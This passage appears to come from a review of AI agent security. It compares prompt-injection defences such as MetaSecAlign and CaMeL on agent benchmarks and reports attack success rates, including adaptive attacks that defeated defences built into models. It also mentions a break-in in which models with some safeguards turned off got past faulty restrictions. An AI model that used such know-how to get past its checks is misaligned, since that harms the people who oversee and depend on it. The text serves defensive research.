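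A robust model may also complete more tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026) compared five defences on AgentDojo and on a new benchmark whose tasks change more as the agent works. The best was MetaSecAlign, a model Meta trained to resist injection, which completed about 80% of AgentDojo tasks under attack and 53.4% on the new benchmark. The defences that used GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks on the new benchmark than GPT-4o did with no defence. But the success rate of attacks on MetaSecAlign rose from 1.9% on AgentDojo to 9.0% on the new benchmark, and the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded far more often.

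### The case for a separate discipline

Agent security may also need methods of its own. Christodorescu and colleagues list several problems that older systems avoided: permissions depend on a conversation, actions may have no fixed meaning, and an agent has to follow some of the instructions it finds. Researchers also have to measure attacks that work only some of the time and trace how information moves inside a model, which operating systems specialists don't normally learn to do.

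New methods don't necessarily make a separate discipline. Web security developed its own rules that still apply least privilege, such as the same-origin policy, which limits what a script from one website can read from another. CaMeL similarly combines a design specific to language models with work on information flow from the 1970s and 1980s. Christodorescu and colleagues want computer security and AI security to cooperate, which supports treating agent security as a specialty within security more than as a separate field.

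### Where the three views disagree

The clearest disagreement is about whether a model should ever make the final decision on a dangerous action. The evidence favours an independent check. Adaptive attackers have defeated many defences inside models, while CaMeL allowed no successful attacks in SecureClaw's 629 AgentDojo test cases. That comparison isn't entirely fair, because the AgentDojo attackers were probably weaker than those who broke the model defences. A fairer test would use the same adaptive attackers and tasks for both kinds of defence.

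The views also differ on whether anyone can write good enough policies. The evidence here is less favourable to systems security. CaMeL's checks blocked at least 17 of 97 legitimate tasks with no attacker present. The results for LLMbda suggest that better engineering could reduce this number. But engineers still have to translate an employee's request into rules, and nobody has a reliable way to do that, which is the best reason to think that agents need new methods.

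Whether systems security can contain more capable models is less clear. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the Hugging Face break-in to poor implementation, because the shared package service violated complete mediation, least privilege and secure information flow. This diagnosis is reasonable, but it suggests that even a leading AI company can find these principles hard to implement. OpenAI had also turned off some of the models' own safeguards, so the incident doesn't show whether a better-behaved model would have stayed within the same faulty restrictions.
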